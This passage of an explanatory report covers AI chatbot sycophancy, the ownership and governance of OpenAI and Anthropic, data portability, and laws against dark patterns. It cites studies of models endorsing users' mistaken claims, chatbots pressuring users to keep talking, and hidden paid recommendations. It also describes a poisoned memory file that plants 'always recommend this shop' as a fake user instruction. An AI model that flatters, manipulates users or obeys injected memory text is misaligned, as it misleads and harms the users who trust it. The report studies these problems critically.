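The models DarkBench tested are now out of date. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a study by Meta researchers, tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages that invite agreement and counted how often each model endorsed or failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The rate ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so sycophancy is not inevitable. An automated judge used in the study matched human decisions about 92% of the time.

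Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the models' average rate of agreement by 7 percentage points, while a profile of someone else made little difference. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users were invented and the messages were meant to be difficult, so these figures don't show how often models flatter people in ordinary use.

Still, the result matters for lock-in, because a chatbot's memory of its user also makes it harder to leave. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In December 2025, Altman sent staff a "code red" memo asking for improvements to ChatGPT, including better personalisation, according to Newsday.

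These studies can't show whether sycophancy has fallen since DarkBench, because they define and provoke it differently. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that just phrasing the user's message as a question instead of a statement can substantially change a model's score.

### Causes other than revenue

Models can become sycophantic before preference training, the stage in which they learn from ratings of their answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined three small models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. After learning from example answers, but before preference training, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

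This is good evidence that ratings are not the only cause, but weaker evidence about ChatGPT, whose developer can draw on ratings from hundreds of millions of users. Yang and colleagues also point out that developers choose the example answers and benefit when sycophancy keeps people engaged.

People's preferences also vary with how researchers ask for them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak overall preference for agreeable answers in three large collections of ratings, and it often appeared where agreement was appropriate. But on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the answer they like, the more agreeable answer won 23 percentage points more often than it lost when users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships. In a collection designed to study different values across five countries, it lost slightly more often than it won. Chatbot Arena votes are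 probably closer to a thumbs-up in ChatGPT.

Good intentions can cause sycophancy too. The same researchers asked an AI model to write marking instructions that reward "supportiveness", and the instructions it wrote favoured answers that "validate their views". They trained a small model with 20 sets of instructions like this, each based on a different value, and it wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time. With instructions that favoured the opposite values, the rate was 36.9%. The researchers chose values likely to cause sycophancy, so the experiment shows only that this can happen.

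Many users want a warm chatbot, and OpenAI gave ChatGPT a warmer tone again in October 2025 because people missed it. Warmth need not involve flattery, since a chatbot can be kind about a user's bakery and still mention that it lacks customers. But a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Research quoted in Schneier's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026) suggests that companies have had little incentive to reduce sycophancy because users prefer it. The same research found that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility for their behaviour.

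Paid subscriptions weaken the incentive to keep people talking, since every extra answer costs the company money. A programmer who pays for working code will also soon notice if the model praises code that doesn't run. But a subscription company still gains if customers feel too attached to cancel, and ads on free plans give it a reason to prolong conversations.

Measuring satisfaction over months would identify users who grow tired of flattery, but not those who are harmed by it and never connect the harm with the chatbot. If the woman with the bakery blames its failure on the weather, she may still be a satisfied user a year later.

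## Can ownership rules or laws protect users?

Ownership rules and laws can both help, but a company's legal form does little for users by itself, because users can't enforce it. Laws that make it easier to leave a service, or make tricking users unprofitable, act more directly on the causes of decline. Most of these laws are too new to tell whether they have improved services.

| Remedy | What it acts on | Who can enforce it |
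|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Directors' freedom to put something ahead of profit | Shareholders with large enough stakes |
| Control by a foundation or trust | Who chooses the directors | The foundation or trustees; for a charity, also state attorneys general |
| Portability and interoperability | The cost of leaving | Regulators, mainly in the EU |
| Bans on dark patterns and manipulation | The profit from a harmful design | Regulators, and sometimes users in court |

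### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and so is OpenAI's business. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors of such companies to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public purpose stated in the company's charter. Users are among the people the company affects.

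But directors owe users no legal duty. If directors are informed and have no conflict of interest, a court will accept their decision unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. The company has to report on its public benefit every two years, but only to shareholders unless its own rules require it to report more widely.

Only shareholders can sue over the balance. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. OpenAI is not yet listed, so its shareholders would need the full 2%, which was worth about $10 billion at its October 2025 valuation. Many investment funds own enough of Anthropic to sue, but a fund that profits from a dark pattern has little reason to sue over it.

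Suppose Attic, the invented marketplace, is a public benefit corporation that exists to reduce waste. Its directors recognize that the page with eight paid listings will make buyers take longer to find things, but approve it because some of the revenue will pay for a repair scheme. Either approving or rejecting the page would probably be lawful. The legal form protects directors who want to treat users well from shareholders who object, but it doesn't force reluctant directors to treat users well. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the form permits directors to consider the public without making them accountable to it.

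There is little evidence that becoming a public benefit corporation changes how a company treats its customers. Kickstarter became one in 2015 and kept its 5% fee, but it had already charged 5% for six years.

### What OpenAI's foundation can stop

OpenAI began as a non-profit, which later set up a business and controlled it. In December 2024 the company proposed ending that control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it to change the plan, and in October 2025 it completed a different restructuring. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out its main powers:

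- The foundation appoints all the directors of the business and can remove them.
- On safety and security matters, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and not shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk limits would allow.

The structure's main advantage is that outsiders can enforce these conditions. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the original plan, reports in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that senior OpenAI executives must also be available to meet the attorneys general's offices every quarter.

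The strongest powers don't cover most of the ways a service gets worse for users. Prices, usage limits and the number of ads are not normally safety matters, so directors can weigh them against profit, as they could at any other public benefit corporation. The foundation could dismiss directors who approved paid recommendations in ChatGPT's answers, but in many cases its board members would be dismissing themselves. Fried and Reiter, two Harvard legal scholars, note in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business.

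OpenAI has since added some independence to its foundation's board. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and is only an observer on the commercial board. But the foundation will receive extra shares if the value of the business rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a reason to favour growth.

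A sycophantic model is a harder case, because it can endanger people. The committee already existed when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, and it could have treated the release as a safety matter. But OpenAI's required tests didn't measure sycophancy, and the committee's power to halt a release is useful only if someone tells it what is wrong.

### Who controls Anthropic

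Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before listing, describes two groups that share control of the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. The seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors.

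Anthropic's trust has five seats, one of them empty. Its members are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They could stop a profitable change that harmed users only by persuading or replacing the directors.

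Others may be able to overrule the trustees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders do so with employees' support. Fried and Reiter, writing before the filing, described a "kill switch" that let a large majority of shareholders end the trust and remove its directors. The trust agreement was not public in October 2026 (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*), so outsiders couldn't check exactly how that would work.

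For now, protecting users depends mostly on the founders. Outside shareholders can't outvote them, so they can turn down revenue that would harm users. They also have less to gain from that revenue than most founders do. Each owns about 240 million shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company, by Lichtenberg's figures. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported before the listing, each stake is worth about $21 billion. Each founder has pledged to give away 80%, which would leave about $4 billion.

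A company still has to pay its bills, though, no matter who controls the votes. Anthropic owes its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars. Mark Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes at Facebook when it began charging brands to reach their own followers.

### Does a promise of "no ads" bind anyone?

Anthropic's promise to keep Claude free of ads is a company policy, which its directors can change. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the motto was not legally binding, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

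Consumer law makes such promises partly enforceable. If Anthropic showed ads while still advertising Claude as ad-free, the FTC could sue it for deception. A customer who had paid for a year of ad-free service might also have a claim. But if the company announced the change in advance and applied it only to new subscriptions, probably neither would have a case.

Regulators may be able to do little about a broken assurance, as Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp shows. In 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for wrongly saying, when it bought WhatsApp, that it couldn't reliably match the two services' accounts. The fine was for misleading the Commission rather than for letting down WhatsApp's users, and it was less than 1% of the $19 billion price announced for the deal.

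A company could bind itself by promising to pay users if it broke a commitment. For example, if it owed each of 50 million subscribers $100 if it ever showed them ads, breaking the promise would cost $5 billion. But circumstances change, and a company that runs short of money might have to close its free plan when users would have preferred a few ads.

### Other kinds of owner

Foundation ownership doesn't necessarily put customers first. The foundations or trusts that control the chocolate company Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk exist to make money for their beneficiaries, according to Altiorem's *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry’s risk*. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, belongs to a non-profit foundation with a public mission. The company still gets most of its revenue from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine.

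Independent guardians can also do harm when they act. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it gave the ice-cream maker's independent directors power to protect its social mission. In 2021 the directors announced they would end sales by the company's Israeli licensee. Fried and Reiter recount that Unilever lost billions in market value and then gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the directors wanted. They see a similar failure in the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, when the board gave in after about 700 of 770 employees threatened to leave. These are only two cases, and an independent review found that the OpenAI dispute was about trust rather than safety. But they suggest that trustees will hesitate to use drastic powers to stop something as minor as an extra ad.

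Users could own a service through a cooperative, which removes the conflict between users and shareholders but makes raising money difficult. OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion in 2026, which is $37.50 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, or $450 for each paying subscriber. Users who own a service can also sell it. Several British building societies, mortgage lenders that belonged to their customers, became listed banks in the 1980s and 1990s after members voted for windfalls of cash or shares. None of them remains an independent bank.

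### Taking your data and contacts with you

*Data portability* is the right to take a copy of one's data to another service. *Interoperability* lets people on different services interact with each other, as email does. Portability is enough for a photo archive, but people who leave a social network also need interoperability to stay in touch with those who remain.

The right to keep a phone number when changing provider is good evidence that exit rights can work. American mobile customers gained this right in November 2003. The economist Minjung Park found that prices then fell by about 1% on plans with the fewest minutes, 5% on medium plans and 7% on the largest. But mobile networks already connected calls to one another, so customers could switch without persuading their friends to switch too.

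Europeans have had a general right to data portability since 2018, under the EU's main privacy law, the GDPR. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which has applied to the largest platforms since March 2024, goes further. It covers "gatekeepers", typically companies worth at least €75 billion whose service has 45 million monthly users in the EU. By the end of 2024 the Commission had named seven, including Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta. Among other things, they must:

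- give users free, continuous access to their data, so that another service can receive it automatically;
- open the largest messaging apps to rivals that ask to connect, starting with text messages and files and later adding group chats and calls;
- let people change default apps easily, and stop ranking their own products above rivals' without good reason.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In April 2025 it fined Meta €200 million for making Europeans choose between paying and accepting personalised ads. Meta later agreed to offer a version with ads that are less personalised from January 2026.

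The effects on switching have been modest so far. Mozilla says Firefox's daily users on iPhones roughly doubled in Germany and France after Apple had to show people a list of browsers, though from a small base. In an American experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, asking people to choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only about one percentage point. When the researchers paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep it. This suggests that a list may not do much by itself, because many people had apparently misjudged Bing and a choice screen can't correct that.

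Messaging has opened up even more slowly. In November 2025 WhatsApp announced connections with two little-used apps, BirdyChat and Haiket. Signal and Threema, better-known rivals that emphasise privacy, declined to connect. When a message goes to another company's app, the sender's app can no longer control what happens to it, and both companies may learn who is talking to whom. Connecting apps also gives spammers another way to reach users.

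Portability carries similar risks. Facebook once let outside apps collect data about their users' friends. One app gathered information on up to 87 million people, and that information reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. A thief who breaks into an account can also export everything in it at once. These dangers are real, though companies sometimes exaggerate them to keep users. Identity checks and a short delay before large exports would reduce the risks but make exporting slightly less convenient.

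#### Moving a chatbot or an agent

The DMA's list of covered services doesn't include chatbots as a category, though one might qualify as a search engine or virtual assistant. Privacy law already lets Europeans request their chats. But under regulators' guidance, the right to portability doesn't cover conclusions the company has drawn about a person, such as a preference for blunt answers. Those conclusions may be why the old chatbot feels better than a new one.

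A full transfer would include past chats, uploaded files, saved instructions and the chatbot's notes about the user. The new service would have to convert these into a form its own model can use. Users should be able to review the data before it is transferred, because chats often contain other people's secrets. A transferred memory file could also carry an attack. If someone slips the sentence "always recommend this shop" into it, the new chatbot may treat that as the user's own instruction.

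An agent's permissions are harder to move. When a user connects an agent to their email, the email provider issues a digital key to that agent alone. Passing the key to a rival would be unsafe, so the new agent has to request its own. A common file format could still transfer the list of connected accounts and the user's limits, such as "ask me before spending more than $200". The user would then spend perhaps an hour approving connections instead of weeks setting up the new agent.

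Rival AI services also need access to the phone's features. In January 2026 the European Commission began proceedings to specify how Google must let them use the Android features that its own assistant, Gemini, relies on.

### Rules on how companies treat users

Conduct rules are meant to make a harmful design cost a company more than it earns. They can help users who will never switch services, but only if regulators notice the design and the penalty is large enough.

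| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, ban on dark patterns | In force since February 2024 |
| EU AI Act, ban on harmful manipulation | In force since February 2025 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Planned, not yet law |
| US click-to-cancel rule | Struck down in July 2025 |
| California's companion chatbot law | In force since January 2026 |

#### Europe

The Digital Services Act bars online platforms from deceiving or manipulating users through their design. The ban exempts small companies and practices already covered by older consumer and privacy laws, including many shopping tricks. It also applies only to services that spread users' content to the public, so it may not cover a companion app that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye in a private chat. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million under the Act,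 partly because anyone could buy the blue tick that once showed that the company had checked an account holder's identity.

Private groups can sometimes use the law too. In October 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom won a court order requiring Meta to let Dutch users keep a feed that isn't based on profiling. Until then, Facebook and Instagram had kept switching people back to the profiling-based feed. Meta said it would appeal.

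The AI Act covers private chats, but its ban on manipulation has a high threshold. All of the following must be true:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

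A chatbot that secretly steers someone to a sponsored ebook could meet the first three conditions but not the fourth. The ban mostly does not cover small harms to millions of people, which are the usual kind in enshittification. A chatbot that encourages a patient to stop taking medication could easily cause significant harm, but lawyers would dispute whether flattery that emerged by accident in training was "purposefully" manipulative. National authorities enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

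The Digital Fairness Act could close some of these gaps. The Commission has said it wants to tackle dark patterns, addictive design and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Its 2024 review estimated that online harm to consumers amounts to at least €7.9 billion a year, and that complying with existing consumer law costs businesses no more than €737 million. Those figures suggest the problem is worth addressing, but they don't show how much of the harm a new law would prevent. The European Parliament and national governments would also have to approve the act.

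#### The United States

The FTC's click-to-cancel rule would have required companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down days before its main provisions were due to take effect, because the agency had skipped a required analysis of the rule's costs. The court didn't decide whether the rule was a good idea.

The FTC can still use a 2010 law that requires online sellers to state the terms, get informed consent and offer a simple way to stop recurring charges. It used that law against Amazon over Prime, and in April 2025 it sued Uber over the Uber One subscription, alleging that cancelling could take up to 23 screens and 32 actions. Uber says most people can cancel in 20 seconds or less. Several states have their own rules, and the law firm Reed Smith reports that a growing number of state privacy laws forbid companies from using dark patterns to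 obtain consent.

Subscription rules could make a large difference. The economists Liran Einav, Ben Klopack and Neale Mahoney found that cancellations jumped when people's payment cards were replaced and they had to actively decide whether to keep a subscription. They estimated that customers' inattention raised sellers' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service. An easy cancel button won't help people who have forgotten they are paying. A rule that stopped charges after six months without use would help them, but it could cut off someone who keeps a backup service for emergencies.

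California's companion chatbot law requires operators to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a plan for responding to users who mention suicide. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be children to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. But the law doesn't ban emotional pressure on adults. A chatbot could still legally say "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", the reply that kept people talking longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment.

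#### Ads in AI answers

General consumer law already covers hidden ads in a chatbot's answers. Reed Smith says regulators may treat certain designs as dark patterns, including ads that look like independent editorial content and comparison sites that seem neutral but rank products by what sellers pay. A chatbot that secretly took money to recommend a mattress would fit both descriptions. EU law also bans disguised advertising.

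Bias is harder to prove in a chatbot than in a search engine, because a biased search page looks the same to everyone who tests it, while a chatbot may answer each person differently. Regulators would need access to the chatbot's hidden instructions, the advertising contracts and a large sample of answers.

Requiring labels may not be enough either. In Salvi and colleagues' ebook experiment, warnings and labels barely reduced the chatbot's ability to sell sponsored books. A ban on taking payment for recommendations would work better. It could still allow labelled ads beside the answer, which would fund free access without having the chatbot itself sell products.

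### The case against new rules

Rules can strengthen the companies they target, because a large firm can spread its legal costs over more customers. If compliance costs $2 million a year, that is 2 cents per user for a service with 100 million users and $20 per user for one with 100,000. In the week after the GDPR took effect, European websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, according to Garrett Johnson and colleagues. Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect faded within the year but lasted among advertising suppliers. Exempting small companies, as the Digital Services Act does, reduces this problem but leaves their users less protected.

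Rules can also make good services worse or keep new ones away. Meta launched Threads, its rival to Twitter, in the EU five months later than in the United States and blamed regulatory uncertainty. A complete ban on ads would harm ChatGPT's users little today, because ads fund so little of the service. It would harm Facebook's users much more, because few would pay what Meta earns from showing them ads.

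Regulators may mistake ordinary pricing for abuse. In Farrell and Klemperer's model, if regulators banned a firm from raising its price later, users would lose at least part of their early discount, and the firm might cut quality instead. This is a good argument against limiting price rises in general, but it does little to justify letting Amazon hide the price of Prime, because no discount depends on customers not knowing they have subscribed.

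### Monopoly or destructive competition?

The right remedy depends on why a service is getting worse. Belleflamme argues that regulators must address declining service under both monopolies and price wars, without trying to run the platforms themselves.

The most useful rules against a monopoly give its customers a workable alternative. Interoperability matters most when users stay because their friends or contacts are there, and portability matters most when they stay because their own records are. Neither would have helped Google's advertisers much, because they needed another search engine with a large audience. Remedies that could help such a rival grow include making Google share its search data and limiting what it pays to be the default search engine. Until rivals grow, customers who stay need rules that restrict how the monopoly can treat them.

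Making it easier for customers to leave an app does little in a price war like the one in Chinese food delivery, because they can already leave. Minimum pay for couriers, or a ban on forcing restaurants to fund promotions, would stop the apps from offering discounts at couriers' or restaurants' expense. Stricter laws against predatory pricing might also shorten such wars, but they could discourage useful discounts.

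A rule that applies to every company can help the companies as well as their customers. Suppose three chatbot companies each earn $20 a year per user, and each could earn $4 more by secretly selling recommendations. If users can't detect the bias, a company that refuses has $4 less per user to spend on improving its model than the two that accept, and may lose users to them. Each company might prefer that nobody sold recommendations but be afraid to be the only one refusing. A ban removes that fear if regulators can enforce it.

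AI companies in late 2026 are closer to a price war than to a monopoly, so rules against paid recommendations and manipulation deserve priority. But portability will be easiest to arrange before agents have spent years learning people's habits, and while newer companies still want to make it easy to leave the market leader.
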